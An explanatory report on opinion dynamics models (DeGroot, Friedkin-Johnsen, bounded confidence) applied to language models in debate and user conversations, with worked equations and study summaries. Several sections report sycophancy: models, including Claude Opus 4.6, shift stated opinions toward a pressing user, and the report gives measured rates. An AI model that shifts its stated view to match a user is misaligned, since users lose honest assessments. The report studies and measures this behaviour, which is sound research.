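# Opinion dynamics models of language models in conversation and debate

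## What the models describe and how they came to be applied to language models

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's opinions change when they hear one another. Its models represent opinions as numbers and use equations to calculate each opinion's next value from the current values. Social psychologists, statisticians and physicists developed these models for human groups, starting in the 1950s. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, which generate the text for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude and now argue with users and with each other.

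In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a user and talk with another in five-turn conversations, in Brazilian Portuguese, about 38 contested topics. In one conversation, the simulated user declared full support for decriminalising abortion and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for its view. Claude first replied that the topic was complex, with substantial arguments on several sides. The user kept pressing, and by the fourth turn Claude said that, from a public health perspective, the evidence favoured decriminalisation.

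Movement of this kind is common. The same researchers had a judge model classify every reply in 300 conversations, not just the last reply in each. The verdict stayed the same over all five turns in 31.5% of the 289 conversations with usable labels. Where the user took a side, 44.0% of conversations began with a reply that did not match that side and ended with one that did. In a separate check, rewording the judging prompt changed 8% of verdicts, so some of this movement is noise in the judging, but noise of that size cannot account for most of it.

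Even models that start with a view often end up agreeing with a user who opposes it. Nogueira and colleagues picked 200 pairs of model and topic in which the model had taken a side when talking to a neutral user, then brought in a user who argued the opposite. With Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user, the model's final reply agreed with the user in 142 of the 200 pairs. The rate varied widely across the thirteen models, and three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Opus 4.6 itself) agreed with the user in only 6 to 27% of cases.

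### What carries an opinion from one turn to the next

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed during a conversation. To produce a reply, the model computes a continuation of the text in its context window. Anything that persists between turns must therefore be in the weights or in that text. The text usually consists of a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the model, and the transcript of the conversation so far.

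A model's weights can encode an opinion that nobody in the conversation has voiced. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of models discuss twelve statements for five rounds. In each round, each model read the other's last message and replied. On a given topic, the pairs typically drifted to the same opinion wherever they had started, and that opinion largely matched the model's answer when prompted alone. The researchers then trained one model, Mixtral, further on Telegram messages about climate change, sorted by opinion. After this training, the opinion the pairs drifted to moved toward the one in the messages.

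Experimenters use the system prompt to assign an opinion. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, told each of 20 agents (separate instances of a model, each with its own instructions) whether to start for, against or neutral on a topic and how much to trust its own previous opinion. They repeated the instructions about trust after every round. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, also restated the assigned opinion before every post, as the agent's "stable perspective", so the agent did not have to remember it from earlier in the conversation.

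The transcript contains everything else, including the model's own earlier replies. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), one model defends a position through ten rounds of rebuttal from another, and both have the full history in context. A question asked to measure a model's opinion can also become part of the transcript. Brockers and colleagues asked each model to rate its agreement after every round, then kept the question out of its context so that it could not affect the next exchange.

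### Debate between models, and sycophancy toward users

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses "debate" in this sense, following a 2024 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues, and distinguishes it from the debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed, in which models argue against each other before a judge. The multi-agent procedure requires little argument. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a model answering in the second round is given the question, its own previous answer, and each peer's answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short rationale, along with a warning that the others may be wrong.

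Sycophancy is a model's shift toward a view because the user holds it rather than because of evidence. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, traces the research to Perez and colleagues, who showed that language models adopt users' stated views on both factual and political questions. Sharma and colleagues later linked sycophancy to training signals, since human raters and the models trained to imitate their preferences reward agreement.

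The "because" in that definition is hard to establish. A user's opinion is some evidence, so even a listener with no stake in pleasing anyone might reasonably move a little toward it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as movement toward the user's belief beyond what its value as evidence justifies, but notes that the quantities needed to calculate this are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. *BASIL* (2025) partly avoids this problem. It first has the model judge a case alone, then adds that a third party predicts a certain outcome, and then replaces the third party with "I", which changes who holds the opinion but not the opinion itself.

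Most measurements are coarser than this. Nogueira and colleagues label a model sycophantic on a topic when its final verdict agrees with the user whichever side the user takes. The median rate across their 13 models was 50.0% of topics when the user asked for the model's opinion, and 78.9% when the user argued a case without asking. Part of the higher figure may be a response to the user's reasons, since a user who argues a case gives reasons for only one side.

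### The common equation

Opinion dynamics models represent opinions as numbers. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual formats, which range from a yes or no, through the five-point scales of opinion surveys, to any value between -1 and 1. This report uses the last format for its stance score, where -1 is full opposition to a claim and 1 is full support. A model also needs a network that determines who hears whom, a starting opinion for everyone, and a rule for updating opinions, all of which *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) defines formally.

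For the models in this field the update rule is nearly always a weighted sum. Write x(t) for a participant's stance in round t and x̄(t) for the average stance of the others it hears. Then

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + p·x̄(t) + s·x(0) + d·b, with a + p + s + d = 1

and none of the four weights is negative.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | stance score | how far a reply supports (up to 1) or opposes (down to -1) a claim |
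| a | self-weight | share of the next stance taken from the current stance |
| p | peer weight | share taken from the stances of others |
| s | stubbornness | share taken from the participant's own first stance, x(0) |
| d | default weight | strength of the pull toward the default stance |
| b | default stance | the opinion a model returns to whatever it was assigned or told |
| ε | confidence bound | distance beyond which another's opinion is ignored |

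Suppose a model starts mildly opposed to a claim, at -0.4, and talks with a user who stays at 0.8 throughout. Let the weights be a = 0.5 on the model's current stance, p = 0.3 on the user's stance, s = 0.1 on the model's initial stance and d = 0.1 on a default stance of 0.2. The first update gives 0.5(-0.4) + 0.3(0.8) + 0.1(-0.4) + 0.1(0.2) = 0.02, which is close to neutral. The next two give 0.23 and 0.335, and the stance eventually settles at 0.44, well short of the user's. If s and d are instead zero and their weight is added to a, the first update moves the model slightly less, to -0.04, but its stance eventually reaches 0.8. The final stance depends on the relative sizes of p, s and d, and a affects how fast the model approaches it.

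Many papers write the same rule as a change instead of a new value. Replacing a with 1 - p - s - d gives

x(t+1) - x(t) = p·(x̄(t) - x(t)) + s·(x(0) - x(t)) + d·(b - x(t))

so that each term is a pull toward some point, proportional to the distance from it. Brockers and colleagues use this form for the pull of the other speaker and the pull of the default stance, and let both weaken as the conversation goes on.

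The classical DeGroot model keeps only the current stance and the stances of others. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds the first stance with weight s, and the remaining weight, 1 - s, is the participant's susceptibility to influence. Bounded-confidence models keep the same two terms as DeGroot's but average only the stances within ε of the participant's own. None of these classical models has a default stance. Probine and colleagues added one because training can leave a language model with a leaning unrelated to the opinion an experimenter assigned to it.

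### From social power to language models

The social psychologist John French published the oldest of these rules in 1956. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) recounts that he wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to steer a group. At each step of his model, everyone adopts the unweighted average of the opinions they can see, including their own. A person's power is the weight of their initial opinion in the group's final opinion. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced a more general version for a different problem, in which experts assign different probabilities to the same events and need a single shared set. His version lets each expert weight the others unequally.

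Repeated averaging tends to produce consensus, which human groups mostly don't reach. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to build lasting disagreement into the equations. In the first, proposed by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen in 1990, people carry their initial opinions, or "prejudices", into every later step. In the second, called bounded confidence, people disregard views too far from their own, which splits a population into clusters. Guillaume Deffuant and co-authors published a version in 2000 in which two people meet at a time, and Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published one in 2002 in which everybody updates at once.

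Researchers in this field first used language models to simulate people. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) objected that the classical equations reduce conversation to an exchange of numbers, and used ChatGPT instead. Ten agents role-played people of varied politics, age and occupation, with initial opinions spread evenly from -2 to 2. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. The topics had known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy.

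The agents simulated people poorly, and by default their behaviour reflected ChatGPT more than the people it was playing. On false claims, their average opinion fell from 0 to -1.33 and the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 1.49 to 0.60, as characters written as believers in a conspiracy tended to drop the belief. Opinions stayed further apart when the researchers told agents to dismiss contrary information.

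Later researchers studied populations of language models in their own right. *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) was an early example. By 2026, Yazici and colleagues were testing DeGroot's equation on networks of language models, and Probine and colleagues were comparing eight variants of the weighted sum. Part of the motive is practical, since language models now post on social platforms and work in teams, and someone may want to predict which opinions a group of them will settle on. Other work still uses language models to simulate people, including *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which takes the DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen, Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant models as baselines.

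### Describing a change and explaining it

An equation can be used to describe how stances move, and the description is good if it predicts how they will move in conversations that were not used to fit it. An equation can also be used to make a causal claim, for example that the language model changed its stance because of what the other speaker said and would not have changed it otherwise. A good description does not establish the causal claim. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, is a highly non-linear system with billions of parameters, and no one supposes that it computes its reply by adding up four stances.

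Yazici and colleagues found that disagreement among their agents shrank at close to the speed DeGroot's equation predicts from the trust weights in the prompts. The equation also predicts that a group will settle on a weighted average of its initial opinions, but this prediction did no better than guessing. It put 32% of final opinions in the right category (for, neutral or against), so something other than averaging determined where the groups settled. Groups that began with a majority in favour of bitcoin could still end up against it.

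The abortion conversation has the same ambiguity on a small scale. Opus 4.6 moved toward a user who favoured decriminalisation, but either peer weight or a default stance on the same side could have produced its five replies. A second conversation with a user on the other side can separate the two, because only the user's pull would reverse. Nogueira and colleagues ran that conversation and a third with an undecided user. Under direct questioning, Opus 4.6 did not reject decriminalisation with any of the three users, so at least some of the apparent persuasion was probably the model expressing its own leaning under pressure.

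Reversing the user's side is an intervention because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. *BASIL*'s switch between "I" and a third party and the further training that moved the meeting point in Brockers and colleagues' dialogues are also interventions. A more drastic option is to build the cause into the agents. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent an explicit numerical belief that follows a Friedkin-Johnsen update, so stubbornness shapes the belief's trajectory by design. The prescribed stubbornness could be recovered from what the agents wrote, although each language model distorted the beliefs in its own way when expressing them.

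Weights that come only from fitting an equation to transcripts have no such backing. Probine and colleagues found that adding a default stance cut the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%, but they caution against interpreting this term as a trait of the language model. It may absorb effects of the prompts, habits of phrasing specific to a topic, or errors in converting posts into numbers.

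## Turning a reply into a stance score

The common equation takes stance scores as its input, but a language model produces text, so researchers either score the messages a model writes to others or ask the model a question and score its answer. The two methods can give different results. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a model may decline to give an opinion when asked for one but still concede a user's points over several turns of argument.

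### Scoring the messages

The simplest tool is a sentiment classifier, a model trained to rate how positive or negative a text sounds. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds and scored every message with Twitter-RoBERTa, a classifier trained on 124 million tweets. They made up the topic so that the agents would bring few prior opinions to it. The topic also suits the classifier, because speaking warmly of Noah is nearly the same as having a high opinion of him.

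On most topics, a reply's tone does not reliably indicate its stance. In the experiments of Probine and colleagues, an agent running on Google's Gemma 3 wrote that a "silent poison" in vaccines had robbed children of their potential. The post is bitter in tone but supports the claim that vaccines cause autism. A Llama 3.1 agent wrote in calm, academic prose that natural variability may affect global temperatures more than previously thought, which counts against the claim that humans cause climate change. A sentiment classifier would probably rate the vaccine post as strongly negative and the climate post as neutral, and both ratings would be wrong as stance scores.

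Probine and colleagues instead compare each post with two reference texts, one for the claim and one against it. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If m is the vector of the message, f that of the "for" text and g that of the "against" text, the stance score is

x = sim(m, f) - sim(m, g), where sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

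Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A post with a similarity of 0.7 to the "for" text and 0.4 to the "against" text scores 0.3. An ordinary embedding works badly because it groups texts mainly by subject, so "I love pineapple on pizza" and "I hate pineapple on pizza" can end up close together. Probine and colleagues used a stance-aware embedding that Vahid Ghafouri and co-authors had trained to keep such pairs apart.

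The range of the score depends on the reference texts. A post identical to the "for" text scores 1 - sim(f, g), which is well below 1 if the embedding puts the two reference texts near each other. When Probine and colleagues reworded the reference texts for gun control and climate change, the scale mainly stretched or shrank. On vaccines, the scores from different wordings agreed less closely, though still strongly. Multiplying every stance by the same factor doesn't change the weights a, p, s and d, but it does change the default stance b and the confidence bound ε. Comparing values of b or ε between papers that measured stance differently is therefore risky.

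To check the embedding scores, the researchers rated 100 climate change posts by Llama 3.1 agents on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated moderately with the scores. The embedding reliably identified posts they rated as strong agreement but was noisier on sceptical ones. The test was small and covered only one model and one topic, and the raters had designed the study.

A second language model can also rate the stance of a message. Yazici and colleagues prompt OpenAI's gpt-5-nano for an integer from -3 (against the topic) to 3 (for it). They call this sentiment analysis, although the scale measures stance. Because single ratings are noisy, they take an agent's average rating over the last 10 of 80 rounds as its final opinion.

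Nogueira and colleagues use a judging model that classifies a reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal, and cites passages from the reply so that a person can check the verdict. Counting agreement as 1, neutrality as 0 and disagreement as -1 turns these verdicts into stance scores. The scores are coarse, because a model that moves from mild to strong support gets the same verdict throughout. Judging is harder when the user argues without asking for an opinion, because the judge has to infer a stance from whether the model conceded, pushed back or stayed balanced, and a model can concede that an argument is strong without accepting its conclusion.

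### Scoring an answer to a question

The most direct method is to ask the model for a number. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, every agent reports its stance from 0 to 100 after each round. These reports had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the agents' stored numerical beliefs. However, the prompts described those beliefs to the agents in words, and turning a description into a number is easier than reporting an opinion that the prompt doesn't describe.

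Brockers and colleagues get more out of one question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The researchers ask for agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5, where each possible answer is a single token, and read off the five probabilities instead of taking the one answer that the model happens to give. They relabel the answers from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and take the expected value, which is the average of the answers weighted by their probabilities p(s):

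x = Σ s·p(s) = -2·p(-2) - p(-1) + p(1) + 2·p(2)

Suppose a model gives "strongly disagree" a probability of 0, "disagree" 0.1, "neither" 0.2, "agree" 0.5 and "strongly agree" 0.2. Its score is -0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, or 0.4 on the scale from -1 to 1.

Some probability always goes to tokens that are not answers, such as the opening of a refusal. Brockers and colleagues keep a measurement only if the five answers have a total probability above 99%, and then rescale them to sum to 1. *Are language models rational?* (2024) defends a similar rule for questions of assent or dissent, in which the strength of a belief is the probability of assent divided by the total probability of assent and dissent. Without a threshold, this rule can mislead. If a model assents with probability 0.06, dissents with probability 0.02 and otherwise declines to answer, the rule gives a strength of 0.06/0.08 = 0.75,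 so a model that would nearly always refuse counts as fairly convinced. Nogueira and colleagues raise the same objection to survey questions, which force a choice and record it as a preference when an actual user would have received a refusal.

Many debates between models concern questions with several possible answers, and a single number on a scale from "against" to "for" doesn't fit them. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) represents a belief about a multiple-choice question as a list of probabilities, one for each answer. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) also uses one number per answer, so it can track support for the correct answer separately. The common equation still applies to each number in the list, and because its weights sum to 1, the updated probabilities do too.

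Studies report scores on different scales, and the distance between two opinions depends on the scale. A gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a gap of 0.2 on a scale from -1 to 1.

| Study | Original score | Stance score x from -1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | integer from -3 to 3 | divide by 3 |
| Probine and colleagues | difference of two similarities | use as it is; the range depends on the reference texts |
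| Nogueira and colleagues | verdict | agree 1, neutral 0, disagree -1, refusal no score |
| Brockers and colleagues | expected value from -2 to 2 | divide by 2 |
| *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* | belief from 0 to 1 | double it and subtract 1 |

### Firm and uncertain answers with the same score

A score of 0 can come from a model that always answers "neither agree nor disagree", or from one that is equally likely to give any of the five answers. Brockers and colleagues separate these cases with Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread:

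H = -Σ p(s)·log₂ p(s)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when one answer has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log₂ 5, or about 2.32, when all five answers are equally likely. The distribution in the worked example has an entropy of 1.76 bits.

Both kinds of zero occur in practice. The researchers asked models with no assigned opinion whether Bach is a greater composer than Stravinsky. Mixtral scored 0.00 with an entropy of 0.00, so it was firmly neutral. DolphinMixtral, a version of Mixtral further trained to remove the effects of alignment training, scored -0.01 with an entropy of 2.01 bits, close to an even spread.

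Entropy is most informative for scores near the middle of the scale. A score of -2 or 2 is possible only if a single answer has all the probability, so its entropy must be 0. Entropy also does not depend on the order of the answers. A model split evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between "neither" and "agree", although the first pair of answers are opposites and the second pair are adjacent on the scale.

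If entropy measures uncertainty, a model's opinion shifts should be less predictable when its entropy is high. Brockers and colleagues grouped their measurements by entropy and compared each group's entropy with the variance of the opinion shifts that followed. The correlation was positive for all six models, from 0.38 for Llama to 0.95 for Qwen. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 10 groups, and those for Llama and DolphinMixtral were not statistically significant. Entropy also explains only a small part of the variation. In the fitted equations, it contributed about a tenth as much to the random spread of shifts as a constant term did.

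### Checking the question

A model may agree with both a statement and its negation. Mixtral scored 1.00 on "Humans do possess free will" and 1.00 on "Humans do not possess free will", with an entropy of 0.00 both times. If only one version had been asked, Mixtral would have appeared to hold a confident opinion about free will. A model may also disagree with both versions, as Grok 4.1 Fast did when it scored -1.00 on the statement that social media has a positive impact on society and -1.00 on its negation.

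Brockers and colleagues therefore ask the models how much they agree with each version after every round. A consistent model's two scores should have equal size and opposite signs. If they don't, half the difference between the scores estimates the stance, and half their sum estimates the tendency to agree with whatever the statement is. For Mixtral on free will, that gives a stance of 0 and an agreement tendency of 1. The researchers instead account for this tendency in their equation, by including a separate pull toward full agreement with both versions. This pull was positive for Llama, negative for Qwen and near zero for GPT-4o mini and Grok.

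The check works best on plain factual or moral claims. A model with no preference between pizza and sushi should be neutral on "Pizza is better than sushi" but can reasonably agree that pizza is *not* better, so the two scores need not be opposites.

Asking a model for its opinion can also change the opinion being measured. If a model answers "4" and that answer stays in the transcript, the model may write its next messages to match, and will then seem to hold its opinion more firmly than it otherwise would. Brockers and colleagues prevent this by keeping the question out of the context. Scoring the messages themselves also prevents it, because the model doesn't have to be asked.

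It also helps to ask an agent for its opinion before the discussion begins, because it may not hold the one it was assigned. Brockers and colleagues told a Llama agent to disagree strongly that vaccinations are necessary for public health. The text meant to establish this persona opened with a refusal to promote anti-vaccination views, and the agent's measured opinion was 1.99, nearly full agreement. A researcher who used the assigned value of -2 as x(0) would have recorded a large change of opinion in the first round that never happened.

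### From a number to words and back

Words convey a stance imperfectly, even with a good question and a careful judge. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* can measure this error because it stores its agents' beliefs as numbers outside the language model. The agents debate whether an invented town should expand its railway (1) or keep to roads (0). The program turns an agent's belief into one of nine fixed phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced" for beliefs close to 0.5. A language model uses that phrase to write a comment of one or two sentences without numbers. A second call to the same model then reads the comment and estimates from 0 to 1 how strongly it supports the railway.

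Plotting the average estimate against the stored belief gives a transfer function, which would be a straight diagonal line if the two were always equal. The stored beliefs and the estimates correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, but a correlation can be high even when every estimate is too low. The two GPT models exaggerated moderate beliefs in both directions. Llama 4 Scout moved every belief somewhat toward roads. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated only the beliefs that favoured roads, so that a belief of 0.35 was estimated as 0.24.

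These errors matter most when they are all in the same direction. In groups of easily persuaded agents whose beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start, the final consensus should have been near 0.50. It was 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and 0.44 for GPT-5.4 mini, whose exaggerations largely cancelled out. But it was 0.15 for Claude and 0.01 for Llama, because each comment pushed its listeners a little further toward roads. Without the stored beliefs, a researcher could easily mistake this drift for a pull toward a default stance on railways.

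Calibration doesn't remove this kind of error. The researchers corrected the reading model's overconfidence by dividing the log-odds of each estimate by a constant, fitted to comments one person had labelled by hand. With a constant of 2, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 doesn't change. The correction pulls both sides toward the middle equally, so it cannot undo a shift toward one side. The transfer function also doesn't show whether the distortion arises in the writing or the reading. Having one model read another's comments could help separate the two, but an ordinary transcript contains no stored belief to compare the words with.

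## Averaging: the DeGroot model

The DeGroot model is the common equation with s and d equal to zero, so that a + p = 1 and each new stance is a weighted average of current ones. For a group it is easier to collect the weights in a matrix W, with one row for each participant. The entry w_ij is the weight that participant i gives to participant j. No entry is negative, and every row sums to 1. If x(t) lists everyone's stances in round t, the rule is

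x(t+1) = W x(t)

or, for participant i, x_i(t+1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + ... + w_in·x_n(t). The entry w_ii is participant i's self-weight a, and the rest of row i divides the peer weight p among the others. The weights stay the same from round to round, whatever anybody says.

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so under this rule the group's stances never leave the range they started in (the convex hull of the initial opinions).

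### A group of three

Suppose agents A, B and C start with stances of 1, 0 and -0.5. A and C each hear only B, while B hears both of them. Their weights are:

| Listener | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first round, A moves to 0.5(1) + 0.5(0) = 0.5, B to 0.25(1) + 0.5(0) + 0.25(-0.5) = 0.125, and C to 0.5(0) + 0.5(-0.5) = -0.25. Applying the same weights again gives the later rounds:

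| Round | A | B | C | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | -0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | -0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.2188 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.1875 |

The group is heading for 0.125. The plain average of the starting stances is 0.167, but B's stance counts for more because both of the others listen to B. To find out how much more, give each agent a position weight π, and require that

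π_j = π_1·w_1j + π_2·w_2j + ... + π_n·w_nj

so that an agent has a high position weight if agents with high position weights listen to it closely. The solution that sums to 1 is 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. If we average the stances with these weights, the result is the same in every round. It is 0.25(1) + 0.5(0) + 0.25(-0.5) = 0.125 at the start and 0.25(0.5) + 0.5(0.125) + 0.25(-0.25) = 0.125 after one round. Once all three agents agree, this average is simply the opinion they share, so they must agree on 0.125.

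French called these position weights social power. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* calculates them for French's version of the line of three, in which B gives a third of its weight to each agent. B's position weight is then 3/7 instead of 1/2, and the same starting stances would lead to a consensus of 1/7, or about 0.143.

The speed depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvector of W is a pattern of stances that one round of averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This group has three such patterns. Full agreement (1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 1, because averaging doesn't change it. Opposition between the two ends (1, 0, -1) has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and opposition between the ends and the middle (1, -1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0. The starting stances are a mixture of the three:

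(1, 0, -0.5) = 0.125·(1, 1, 1) + 0.75·(1, 0, -1) + 0.125·(1, -1, 1)

After one round the last pattern is gone, and from then on the opposition between A and C halves every round.

In larger groups, too, the pattern that fades most slowly determines how long disagreement lasts. Its eigenvalue, λ₂, is the second largest in absolute size, and disagreement eventually shrinks by a factor of |λ₂| per round. The number of rounds needed to halve it is

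ln 2 / (-ln |λ₂|)

which is 1 for λ₂ = 0.5 and about 6.6 for λ₂ = 0.9. Adding connections generally lowers λ₂, and raising self-weights tends to increase it. If 20 agents all heard each other equally and each had a self-weight of 0.8, λ₂ would be 0.8 - 0.2/19 = 0.79, and disagreement would halve about every three rounds.

### When averaging leads to consensus

If every participant gives its own stance some weight, the stances always settle. They settle on a single value, whatever the starting stances, if at least one participant's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through a chain of listeners. The sizes of the nonzero weights affect how quickly the group agrees and on what value, but not whether it agrees.

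Consensus fails if the group contains two sets of participants who never hear each other, or two participants with self-weights of 1 and different opinions. A third participant who listens equally to those two will end up halfway between them. Without self-weights, opinions may never settle, because two participants who each copy the other completely will swap opinions forever.

For a connected group, the DeGroot model predicts that the stances converge, that they do so at the speed given by λ₂, and that they meet at the average given by the position weights. Any of these predictions can fail while another holds. Suppose that in the group of three, something lowers every stance by 0.05 after each round. The gaps between the agents still halve every round, because an equal shift doesn't change them. But the opinion they are converging on falls steadily, reaching -0.125 after five rounds instead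 of staying at 0.125. If we measured only disagreement, the group would fit DeGroot's equation perfectly even though it had changed sides.

### Twenty agents with stated weights

Yazici and colleagues tested all three predictions on their groups of 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each group discussed one of eight topics, such as bitcoin, euthanasia or remote work, for 80 rounds on a network that was usually random and sparse. The prompts instructed "self-confident" agents to form each new opinion by giving their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and other people's opinions a weight of 0.20. For "open-minded" agents, the weights were 0.60 and 0.40. The researchers therefore knew W in advance and could calculate the predictions without fitting anything.

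The agents' opinions converged. When the researchers rescaled stances to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation in 50 bitcoin discussions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve (R² = 0.965). Over all 315 experiments with stated weights, the final standard deviation averaged 0.083. It was 0.165 when the researchers removed the numerical weights from the prompts but kept the two personalities, so the explicit weights produced part of the agreement.

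To test the speed, the researchers ran 113 more experiments in which the self-confident agents' self-weight varied between 0.65 and 0.90, which gave a wider range of λ₂. They counted the rounds until the standard deviation halved and grouped the experiments by λ₂. The average halving times closely matched the formula.

The predicted meeting point was wrong, with a typical error of 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.64 on the scale from -1 to 1. It put final opinions in the right category (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

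The three-way test was weak because the predictions hardly varied. The researchers assigned starting opinions at random in equal proportions, and a weighted average of 20 such opinions is usually close to neutral. A further 150 experiments are more informative because the researchers gave most agents in each group the same starting opinion. DeGroot's equation predicts that such a group will usually end up on the majority's side. Majorities against bitcoin tended to hold, but majorities in favour of it sometimes did not. The bias on veganism was in the opposite direction. Yazici and colleagues attribute these biases to Gemini's training, which would make them default stances.

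How well DeGroot's equation fits the agents also varies with the language model. Among the agents that He and colleagues tested, those running on DeepSeek V3 followed the equation most closely and those running on Mistral Large least closely.

### Measuring one update at a time

A discussion among 20 agents combines many updates, so it is hard to tell from the result which updates departed from averaging. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single updates in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model's opinion was a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that it gave to a claim. The 45 claims included truths (octopuses have three hearts), popular falsehoods (goldfish have a three-second memory) and open questions.

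In each trial, the transcript showed a credence as the model's own earlier answer. The next message reported another participant's estimate and asked the model to update its own. The model's credence and the peer's estimate each took seven values from 0.05 to 0.95, giving 49 combinations, and four wordings presented the peer's estimate as neutral, certain, hesitant or merely long-winded. In a control condition, the message only asked the model to reconsider. Like Brockers and colleagues, Dhayalkar calculated the new credence as an expected value over the possible answers.

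In DeGroot's equation with a single peer, the peer weight is the fraction of the gap that the model closes:

p = (x(t+1) - x(t)) / (x̄(t) - x(t))

A model that moves from 0.20 to 0.35 after hearing 0.80 has closed a quarter of the gap, so p = 0.25. A move to 0.90 would make p greater than 1, and a move to 0.10 would make it negative, but DeGroot's equation allows only values from 0 to 1.

All eight models often broke this limit. The last two columns of the table cover pairs of updates in which two agents hear each other. If both have the same peer weight, their average credence shouldn't change.

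| Model | New credence outside the range of the two | Outside the range and against the model's drift without a peer | Moved away from the peer | Shift in the pair's average, true claims | Shift in the pair's average, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | -0.070 |
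| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | -0.025 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | -0.015 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | -0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | -0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | -0.084 |

Dhayalkar interprets movement away from the peer as active repulsion, but the measurements don't establish this, because a pull toward some third opinion can have the same effect. For example, with a = 0.6, p = 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 on a default stance of -1, a model at 0 on the scale from -1 to 1 that hears a peer at 0.4 moves to 0.04 - 0.3 = -0.26. It ends up farther from the peer even though the peer's opinion pulled it closer. In the control condition, the models drifted without being told anything. In every model except the smallest, most of the escapes from the range went in the direction of this drift.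 The rest, between 3.7% and 12.7% of updates in the seven larger models, need another explanation.

The small shifts in the pair's average matter more in a long discussion because they accumulate. Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds and compared them with DeGroot averaging in which each agent moved halfway to the peer it heard. Averaging predicted the next round fairly well, but its error was 1.28 to 4.05 times that of an update rule interpolated from the grid measurements, partly because its weight was fixed at one half instead of fitted. It predicted the final opinion less well. When Qwen2.5-3B agents discussed a false claim, their credence fell, while DeGroot averaging predicted a rise toward the group's starting average.

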